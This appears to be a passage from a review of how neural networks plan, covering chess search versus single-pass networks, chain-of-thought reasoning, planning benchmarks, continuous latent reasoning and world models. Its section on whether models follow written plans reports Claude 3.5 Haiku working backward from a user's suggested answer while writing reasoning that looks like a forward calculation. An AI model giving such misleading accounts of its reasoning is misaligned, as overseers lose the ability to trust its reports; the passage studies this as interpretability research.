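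Networks without search have also improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a transformer designed around the geometry of the chessboard and trained on the results of Leela's searches. In a tournament where the 270-million-parameter network's rating was fixed at 2299, the new network scored 2374 with a single pass per move and about a fiftieth of the computation. Putting it into the full Leela engine also made that engine more than 100 points stronger. Better networks thus improve play both with and without search, so they haven't made search redundant. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search.

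These ratings come from several scales. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) warns against comparing ratings from engine tournaments with ratings against people on Lichess. Ratings can differ even between two engine tournaments, since *CHSM8* rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 instead of 2299. Comparisons within one tournament are safer, and they show that a good network can matter more than search. In the same tournament, the smallest DeepMind network scored 2403 without search and ChessLFM scored 2001 with it.

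Search can also do badly when players can't see the whole game. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tests a search program on a game with hidden cards. Before each playout, the program deals the unseen cards at random and plays as if it could see them, so it may rely on a plan that works only for someone who knows the cards. With 120 playouts per move, it beat an expert opponent 26% of the time, less often than the trained networks did. A version that could see the actual cards won 85% of the time. The search used no learned network, so these results don't show how much search would have helped one.

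### Two systems in between

Some systems share features of both AlphaZero's search and a single forward pass. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, on text records of board games. Given a position as text, MAV lists legal moves with a value for each, then outputs the best one. It can also output the position that a move leads to.

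MAV can use search in two ways. In external search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search but gets all its information from MAV, including the legal moves and the resulting positions. In internal search, MAV is trained on search trees written out as text, so that it writes a small tree of its own before choosing a move. In one example, MAV initially ranked a move to d6 first, but after writing out the replies to its top three moves, it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move.

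In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a search program or a written tree. Their model, DiffuSearch, receives a position followed by blanks for the next four moves and the positions between them. It fills in every blank, then a program erases the entries with the lowest probabilities and the model fills those in again, over 20 rounds. Unlike in an ordinary language model, each token can depend on later ones, so the model's prediction of the third move can affect the first.

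Trained on data from 100,000 games, DiffuSearch scored 1995 in a tournament. An ordinary transformer that named the best move scored 1467, and adding 100 simulations of tree search raised this only to 1469. The search needs good estimates of positions, but the network that supplied its estimates scored 1078 when it chose moves by itself. All these models had about seven million parameters and far less training data than the 270-million-parameter network. The experiment therefore shows that DiffuSearch beats a search with a weak network, but we don't yet know whether it would beat one with a strong network.

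It is also unclear how much searching DiffuSearch does. In a smaller experiment, Ye and colleagues changed what the training data contained after the first move and measured how often the model then chose Stockfish's move:

| Future in the training data | Chose Stockfish's move |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and random positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves with the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
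| Stockfish's moves with the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Most of the gain came from random moves with correct positions. A random continuation gives little information about whether the first move was good, so the model seems to have improved mainly by learning how moves change the board. But an ordinary transformer trained on the same sequences as the model in the last row reached only 27.4%, so the ability to draw on later tokens, or the repeated rounds, must also contribute. One could test for look-ahead more directly by changing a predicted later move and checking whether the first move changes.

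### Whether the system compares alternatives

AlphaZero's search keeps a separate record for each candidate move, so it can return to one in a later simulation. A network that chooses a move in a single pass may represent parts of several lines of play, as Leela seems to, but it has no later step in which to return to any of them.

The intermediate systems vary in how many alternatives they consider and how far they follow them. The 270-million-parameter network rates every legal move but looks only one move ahead. In the published tests of internal search, MAV wrote trees up to two levels deep with up to four moves per position. DiffuSearch revises a single line of play. To compare first moves properly, it would have to add up the probabilities of all their continuations, and about 31 legal moves per position give more than 900,000 four-move sequences. It therefore looks for the most probable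 combination of a first move and one continuation.

Unlike a single pass, a search tree, whether held in memory or written as text, keeps a record of rejected options that a later step can use. This is a difference in kind, while the number of alternatives and the depth of the search are differences of degree.

### Whether more computation improves the answer

Schultz and colleagues ran external search with different numbers of simulations. They used ordinary chess and Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The ratings for each game are relative to a simple search program at 0:

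| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 |
| 250 | 1542 | 1432 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling adds about 60 points in chess. Internal search also played better when MAV wrote larger trees.

A single pass can't use extra time. Training a deeper network can help, but when Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, accuracy stopped improving at about 16 layers. DiffuSearch chose modestly better moves with more rounds. It improved more when it predicted further ahead, but the researchers mainly trained a separate model for each distance.

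A system either can or can't use extra time after training, but this doesn't separate search programs from networks, since the recurrent Sokoban network also solved more levels when it had extra passes before moving. Among systems that can use extra time, the benefit varies, and with a poor value network it can be almost nothing.

### Whether the system can guarantee that it misses nothing

Some search methods guarantee their results. Pure alpha-beta search skips a branch only when it has proved that the branch can't affect the choice, so it finds the best move to a given depth according to its evaluation function. For chess positions with up to six pieces, and some with seven, programs have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the best move in a table. A neural network's output has no such guarantee, however accurate the network is.

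In practice, Monte Carlo tree search can miss a winning move that its network considers unlikely. Suppose the network gives a winning sacrifice a prior probability of 0.001, and the leading move has an average value of 0.5. The sacrifice's score rises slowly as the program tries other moves. With the schedule in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, where the exploration weight grows with the number of visits, the program would first try the sacrifice after roughly 44,000 simulations. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training, though it also added random noise to the priors for the current position, which gives unlikely moves a better chance of being tried.

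The selection formula will eventually lead the program to try every move with a nonzero prior, but time can easily run out before it tries a good move that the network has underrated. Even Stockfish skips some branches based on rules of thumb, such as the assumption that making a move is usually better than passing. Exhaustive search therefore differs in kind from all other methods, including those of the strongest engines and the networks.

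### Unfamiliar positions

A search program that has the rules of chess can generate the legal moves in any position, however strange. But it depends on its network to evaluate most of the positions it reaches, and the network's estimates may be poor for positions unlike its training data. Searching further ahead helps if it leads to positions that are easier to judge, such as checkmate.

The networks handle positions they haven't seen fairly well. Between moves 20 and 50 of its games, almost none of the positions MAV faced were in its training data. On randomly generated boards that would never come up in normal play, its chosen move was legal 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% on ordinary puzzles. A legal move isn't necessarily a good one, so Chess960 is a better test of strength. The 270-million-parameter network rated 3 points above MAV in ordinary chess but 70 points below it in Chess960,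 perhaps because only MAV had trained on that variant. Search with 2,000 simulations helped MAV about equally in both, adding 340 points to its rating in chess and 324 in Chess960.

These differences in playing strength are a matter of degree. Calculating a move's consequences from the rules differs in kind from predicting them from experience, but this distinction doesn't match the one between search and single passes. DiffuSearch and external search with MAV both predict the consequences. About half of the moves that DiffuSearch's standard version predicted for the third future step were illegal.

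### Cost per decision

A search with 800 simulations runs the network about 800 times. Even comparing moves one level deep, by having the network from Monroe and colleagues evaluate every legal move, took twenty times the computation and raised the network's rating by 92 points. In the hidden-card game, the trained network took 0.0003 seconds per move, while the search with 60 playouts took one to two seconds.

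Training a network to imitate a search saves time overall only if the network is used enough to make up for the time spent labelling its training data. Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to rate all the legal moves in a typical position at 50 milliseconds each. If a network saved all of that time on each move, it would have to make about 500 million moves to offset the 8,864 days of labelling. A network that many people use can reach that total, but one that plays a few thousand games cannot.

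DiffuSearch falls between explicit search and a single pass. Predicting further ahead makes its input longer but doesn't require another run for each position, so the time per move increases only slightly.

### Whether people can inspect the process

AlphaZero's tree records which moves the program considered, how often it followed each one and what value it found. In the worked example, the tree shows that the program stopped favoring A once it searched the opponent's reply. This explanation is reliable because the program chooses its move from these numbers. The tree doesn't show why the network rated the position after that reply at −0.5, so that part of the decision is as hard to inspect as a single pass.

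When a network produces its output in a single pass, researchers have to reconstruct the reasons for that output with probes, patching and similar methods. Network design can make this easier. Monroe and colleagues studied a network that predicts human chess moves and treats each square as a token. They found features for tactics such as forks and pins, and could see which squares activated them. They describe these findings as preliminary.

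DiffuSearch and internal search both produce a predicted future that people can read. MAV wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of the positions tested. However, this prediction isn't necessarily the reason for the move. AlphaZero's program computes its move from the search tree by a fixed rule, so the tree determines the move by design. MAV generates its final move with further forward passes, which can draw on the written tree but don't have to follow it, so researchers have to test whether the tree determines the move.

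## Planning by writing out intermediate steps

MAV can write a small search tree before it chooses a move. Language models do something similar on ordinary problems when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing out the reasoning gives the model two things that a single forward pass lacks.

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model carry out a longer chain of computation. If a result emerges at layer 50, only the layers above can use it. Once the model writes the result as a token, the next pass takes in that token at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe this as an increase in the network's effective depth. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, cite proofs about graph reachability, the problem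 of telling whether a route of one-way connections leads from one point to another. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem in one pass for graphs of every size. It can if it writes out intermediate steps, and on the order of n² steps are enough for a graph with n points.

Writing out intermediate steps also gives the model a record that it can revise. It can write "that doesn't work", return to an earlier line and continue from there.

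### Restacking three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

A model that answers directly has to choose its first move in a single pass. Moving C to the table isn't part of the goal, so to choose that move the model has to work out in the same pass that A must move and that C is in its way. Moving B onto C is a more obvious first move because it achieves half of the goal immediately, but it leaves A under both other blocks. The model then has to undo the move, which makes the plan five moves long instead of three.

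If the model writes out its reasoning first, it can try the tempting moves without committing to them:

| Written step | Arrangement | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put B on C | B on C on A | A is at the bottom, so abandon this |
| 2. Return to the start | C on A, B alone | |
| 3. Put C on the table | A, B and C all alone | A and B are both free to move |
| 4. Put A on B | A on B, C alone | B can't move onto C now, so abandon this |
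| 5. Return to step 3 | A, B and C all alone | |
| 6. Put B on C | B on C, A alone | |
| 7. Put A on B | A on B on C | Goal reached |

The final answer contains only steps 3, 6 and 7. Each row takes several tokens, and therefore several forward passes. At step 5 the model can also look up the arrangement it wrote at step 3 instead of working it out again.

A chain of thought doesn't have to include backtracking. A model might explain only the correct moves, but then it has to get every move right the first time. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) points out that in the worst case this still requires a search within a single forward pass.

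### Training on written searches

Most of the text language models learn from contains finished solutions without the failed attempts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more if it sees the failures too. They used Countdown, a game where players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. There are 24 possible first steps (six pairs of numbers and four operations) and 1,152 complete sequences.

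Gandhi and colleagues used simple search programs with 12 different strategies to write out 500,000 searches, only about 57% of which found a solution. They trained one model with 250 million parameters on these searches and another on clean solutions to the same problems. On problems with new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. The model trained on searches also writes many more tokens per problem, which gives it more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from mistakes.

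The first model didn't follow any one of the programs closely. It solved slightly fewer problems than they did on average, but it had the harder task of doing the arithmetic itself, and it made about two errors per search. After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the Stream of Search models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the programs could solve.

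A written search can be too long for the model. With five numbers instead of four, one search can take 60,000 tokens, but these models could handle only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that the Stream of Search data therefore came from programs that used rules of thumb to shorten the search, which made the programs less successful.

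Saparov and colleagues studied how well transformers learn to search when they have practically unlimited training data. Their models received a graph, a start and a goal, and had to predict the next point on the route. A model trained on randomly generated graphs, where the goal is usually a step or two away, did badly when the goal was further. A six-layer model trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless became almost perfect. It had learned to store, for each point, a set of other points reachable from it, and to merge these sets from layer to layer. If one layer has recorded that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 leads to 5, the next can record that 1 leads to 5. In principle, this doubles the distance covered at every layer.

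On larger graphs, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the network bigger didn't reliably help. Saparov and colleagues then had the models write out their search one step at a time, with backtracking. Three layers were then enough for every graph size they tried, but the models still struggled more as the graphs grew. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Saparov and colleagues infer that scale alone won't produce robust search. This extrapolates a long way from very small networks trained on one task, and they accept that much larger models or other training methods might succeed.

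### Planning benchmarks and disguised names

The benchmark *PlanBench* (Valmeekam et al., 2022) made block puzzles a standard test for language models. It includes 600 Blocksworld problems, which use three to five blocks and require plans of 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 failed almost all of these problems when the names in them were disguised.

In the disguised version, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The disguise is meant to show how much a model relies on familiar wording, but the new words have misleading meanings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a case in which Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter stopped the response. Models may also have seen the published disguise during training, and using random strings instead avoids both problems.

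OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did much better than earlier models. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings, where earlier models had solved none. The length of its reasoning didn't correspond to the number of arrangements a search would have to examine, which suggests it wasn't simply running a conventional search in text.

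Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems, and have since added models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task:

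| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

These results overturn the claim that language models can't solve planning problems, at least where any valid plan will do, but they don't show that the models search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. On the three-block puzzle, this method gives the shortest plan without reaching a dead end. The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In Spanner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved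 22.

Replacing names with random strings doesn't completely hide a familiar problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Sokoban, Blocksworld and two other domains from their structure alone, but it never identified the remaining four. Compared with ordinary names, random strings reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven in each group of four domains, so recognising the puzzle doesn't seem to explain much of the result.

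The conventional planners still need far less computation. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. They are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

### Reasoning in continuous hidden states

When a model writes a token, it discards most of what the final hidden state contained. If two next steps looked almost equally good, the text records only one. Hao and colleagues avoid this with Coconut, a method that feeds the final hidden state back into the network as the next input at each reasoning step instead of choosing a token. They call each hidden state used this way a continuous thought. During training, they start with written reasoning and replace it with continuous thoughts one step at a time.

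A single vector could in principle hold several branches of a search. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, each point v on a graph has its own vector u(v), at right angles to all the others. If V_c is the set of points within c steps of the start, the continuous thought after c steps is

t_c = ( 1 / √|V_c| ) × Σ u(v), summed over every v in V_c

Suppose the start r leads to a and b, a leads to c, and b leads to d. The first thought is (r + a + b)/√3 and the second is (r + a + b + c + d)/√5, where each letter stands for that point's vector. At each step, attention finds every connection that starts at a point already in the sum and adds the point where it ends. To decide which of d and an unconnected point e is reachable, the model compares each one's vector with the thought, which gives a score of 1/√5 for d and 0 for e. A written chain of thought would have to choose between a and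 b, and might have to go back and try the other.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve reachability this way in as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is always less than the number of points, n. The best known result for written reasoning uses on the order of n² steps, but nobody has proved that it needs that many. Each thought lists the points the search has reached but not the paths to them, so it is easier to use for checking whether a point can be reached than for finding a route.

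Whether trained models work like this is less certain. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA, a reachability puzzle in words ("Every dax is a wug"), and on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems:

| Method | Correct on ProsQA | Correct on GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same training stages, no continuous thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |

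Nearly all the improvement on ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to require search, came from training the model in stages. In maths, the continuous thoughts clearly improved results, but written steps worked better.

Hao and colleagues also made the model switch to words partway through. In one example, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33, after the first thought, but after the second it gave 0.87 to a word on a different branch. They interpret this as a breadth-first search. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) objects that the model had to produce these steps only because the researchers asked it to continue in words, and that it settles on its answer early if asked for it directly.

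In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the continuous thoughts from four fine-tuned language models, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer dominated the hidden states from the start, so the models apparently found it in a single pass and copied it along. By contrast, the thoughts of a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task gave weight to several possible next points, and removing them cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Among models of about 15 million parameters, wide and shallow ones did better than narrow and deep ones. This fits the theory, because a wider vector has room for more separate directions.

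The best causal evidence also comes from small models trained from scratch. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, made pairs of graphs that differed only in two swapped connections, which changed the right answer. They transplanted a continuous thought from one run into the other. Early thoughts could change the answer when the swap was near the start of the route, but only later ones could when it was further along, as expected if the search spreads outward from the start. The model always used six thoughts and had trained on routes of 3 to 6 steps, but it also did well on routes of 7 to 12, so a thought must sometimes cover more than one step.

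The pattern was clear only in a model that had to answer from the thoughts alone, and weaker in one that could still look back at the prompt, as ordinary language models always can. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a larger model, which has 3.5 billion parameters and runs some of its layers repeatedly, switched from one leading answer to another in 32% of cases. This resembles backtracking, but the switch alone doesn't show that the model explored the first answer and rejected it.

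### Whether the model follows its written plan

The reasoning that a model writes may not be what produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Haiku can't compute that cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4.

The attribution graph shows that the network worked backward from the suggested answer, 4, and chose 0.8 because multiplying it by 5 in the coming step would give 4. (The true cosine is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.) This is also a case of backward planning, although the text reads as a calculation from the cosine to the answer. On an easier problem with the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the written steps, so Haiku's reasoning isn't always constructed this way.

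A model's written steps can also leave out what decided its answer when no one has suggested an answer. Cheng and Zhang trained a model to write a proof, connection by connection, before answering. The model tended to choose its first step by a shortcut, preferring points with few connections leading in and many leading out. When the researchers rearranged the connections so that the shortcut pointed the wrong way, the model got both the first step and the final answer wrong more often. The written proof could not have included this preference, because the proofs in the training data list only the connections along the route.

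In other cases the text matters less than it appears to. Cheng and Zhang cite studies in which researchers replaced or removed part of a model's reasoning without hurting the final answer. The model may have already known the answer or reconstructed the missing part from what was left.

This affects how much Gemini's reasoning on the disguised planning problems can tell us. The model has clearly recognised a puzzle as Sokoban if its text says so, but it may also have recognised Spanner in its hidden states without ever mentioning it. The four unidentified domains are therefore a less clean test than they seem. It is easier to confirm that the model used the recipe for Blocksworld, because a plan that follows it starts by moving blocks to the table.

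A more direct test is to edit the written reasoning and let the model continue. In the three-block example, a researcher could change step 3 to say that C is still on A. A model that relies on its text should then try to move C again, while a model that had formed its plan before writing would continue with B.

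## Predicting how an environment will respond

To restack three blocks, a model has to predict where each block will be after every move. A system that browses a website or plays a video game also has to predict what its actions will do, and its plans can only be as good as those predictions.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond, although *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people also use the term for video generators and many kinds of simulators. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a world model as one that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. People often use the same term for two other abilities. State tracking means working out the present state from what has happened so far. Long-run summary means predicting which states a system will probably visit later, but not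 the steps that lead to them. A network can have one of these three abilities without the others.

### Tracking the present state

The standard test case for state tracking is Othello, a board game in which placing one disc can flip many of the opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a GPT-style model that was trained on lists of moves, without a board or rules, and learned to produce moves that were nearly always legal. A non-linear probe could read the colour of each square from the model's hidden states, but linear probes did badly. When the researchers altered the board represented in those hidden states, the model's moves could change to suit the new position.

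*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the linear probes had failed because the model represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work with those labels, and adding simple vectors to the hidden states controls the model's moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features.

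The moves already played fully determine an Othello board, so these results don't show that the model predicts anything about later positions. The model could track the board perfectly and use it only to determine which moves are legal now.

### Predicting the result of an action

AlphaZero's search relies on a program that has the rules of chess. MuZero, a later DeepMind system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. It has three parts:

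h₀ = represent( observation )

( reward, h₊ ) = dynamics( h, action )

( p, v ) = predict( h )

MuZero's learned model has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. MuZero can then run a tree search over hidden states without generating future boards or screens.

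During training, MuZero feeds the actions from a recorded game into its dynamics function, which predicts the next hidden state, and adjusts itself to reduce errors in the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities. The hidden state doesn't have to match the board, so it can leave out details that don't affect the score, such as a moving background in an Atari game, but people can't easily interpret the futures it predicts. MuZero matched the superhuman play of earlier systems at chess, shogi and Go, and set new records on Atari games.

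The Dreamer systems also predict compressed states, but they train these states to contain enough information to reconstruct the original image. Dreamer then uses its world model to generate imagined sequences of play and trains a policy on them by reinforcement learning. In the real game, the policy chooses each action without a search, much as in amortised planning.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first Dreamer to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. In tests of which training signals mattered, Dreamer's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations and much less on predicting rewards and values, the kind of signal MuZero relies on.

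*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a model of the game with two billion parameters from recordings, then practised inside that model. It did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. Practising inside the model also worked better than copying the recorded players. Agents that only copied the players did better when they started from the world model's representations than from Google's Gemma 3 or from scratch. Learning to predict the game therefore helped them choose actions even without simulated practice.

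A model that generates realistic video may still be of little use for planning. If it learned from recordings in which drivers always brake at a red light, it can correctly predict that the car will stop, but it may have learned nothing about what happens if the driver accelerates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore requires a world model to predict how interventions change the environment, including the hidden variables that matter for control. Some newer models predict future observations and actions together, which makes it harder to tell from their output whether they have learned the effects of actions or only what usually happens.

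### Summarising the long-run future

Sometimes an agent needs to know where it will end up but not how it gets there. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores this information. For a state s and a possible later state s′, it is

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ × 1( state at time t is s′ ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, …

This is the expected number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows its usual policy. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later visits count for less.

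Take a chain in which A always leads to B, B always leads to C, and the episode ends at C. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that starts at A visits A immediately (1), B after one step (0.9) and C after two (0.9² = 0.81):

| Starting state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can learn these rows without simulating the chain. After moving from A to B, it can update A's row to 0.9 times B's row, plus 1 in the entry for A itself, which gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

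If C is worth 10 points and the other states are worth nothing, A's value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the reward moves to B, A's value becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent doesn't have to relearn anything about the chain. Changes to the route are harder for the agent to handle. If a door opens from A straight to C and the agent starts using it, A's row should become 1, 0 and 0.9, but the stored row stays wrong until the agent learns from new experience. An agent with a model of single steps could add the door to its model and work out the consequences at once.

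The entries in a successor representation depend on the agent's policy. In an example from *Predictive representations* (2024), one entry is 0.16 when the agent moves at random and 0.66 when it takes the shortest path to its goal. That review describes the successor representation as a compilation of the step-by-step model, since it keeps the totals without the individual steps.

This gives another way to interpret some of the probe results on text. A hidden state from which a probe can predict the subject of the next paragraph could contain a summary of what usually follows, without representing the sentences in between.

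### Whether capable agents must have a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assume that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
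- the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation;
- for every goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, someone who only observes the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ( (n − 1)(1 − δ) ) )

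The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 30% of the time. The agent can pull the left lever, which commits it to getting the light to come on at most r times in ten presses, or the right lever, which commits it to more than r times.

| r | Chance of at most r | Chance of more than r | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
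| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when r goes from 2 to 3 only if the light's probability is between about 26% and 36%, so the observer can infer this range without pressing the button. More presses narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens the range.

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.024 for n = 1,001. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times the true probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

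The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. An agent that only has to turn on a light with its next press needs to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether the buttons work 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that no one can derive a useful bound on the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. Language models produce one token at a time, but that doesn't automatically exempt them from the theorem, because their training loss depends on the exact probability they give each token and not just on which token they rank highest.

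The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses a model to make them. A table that listed the best action for every goal and situation would satisfy the assumptions. An observer could extract the probabilities from the table even though it would never simulate anything. The Sokoban experiments are stronger evidence of planning because researchers found and changed a plan inside the network.

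*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the assumptions. It extends the proof to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The result also covers environments that the agent can't fully see, which Cifuentes admits is odd. Even if all states look identical, the agent can win the bets by choosing the right lever and then moving at random, and it may reach a goal without detecting that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

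*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents with a partial view of their environment need a memory that separates situations with different futures, even if they perform well only on average. This applies only to differences that matter for the goals the agents are tested on. If none of those goals depends on which of two rooms an agent is in, the agent may treat the rooms as one.

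### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

A model can score very well on next-step prediction while encoding almost nothing about the environment's state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game like Connect Four, but with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full.

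Two stricter tests compare the continuations a model allows after different sequences. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they lead to different states, and the model should find the continuations that are possible in one state but not the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride started with an origin and destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks between the two points:

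| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression (precision) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (precision) | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But the street map that researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain this, because routes from the real map, corrupted at the same error rate, gave a map much closer to the true one.

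The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with the legal turn it considered least likely. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The random-walk model, whose training had included many situations that an efficient driver never meets, still produced valid routes every time with 10% replaced. Similarly, in Othello, a model trained on artificial games passed these tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

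These findings are compatible with the theorem, which applies to agents that succeed at almost any goal in their environment. The shortest-route model can't reach its destination after a few wrong turns. It may not need a coherent map because its task is narrow.

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested what a model carries over to a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999), then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe them, they got a different, nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems.

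They found something similar when they retrained an Othello model to output the whole board. The board often had errors, but the legal moves on it were still the right ones. The model seemed to keep just enough information to determine which moves could come next. By contrast, the belief states in the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept distinctions that didn't affect the next token.

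Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the orbit model explains much of its failure. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the model could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
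|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
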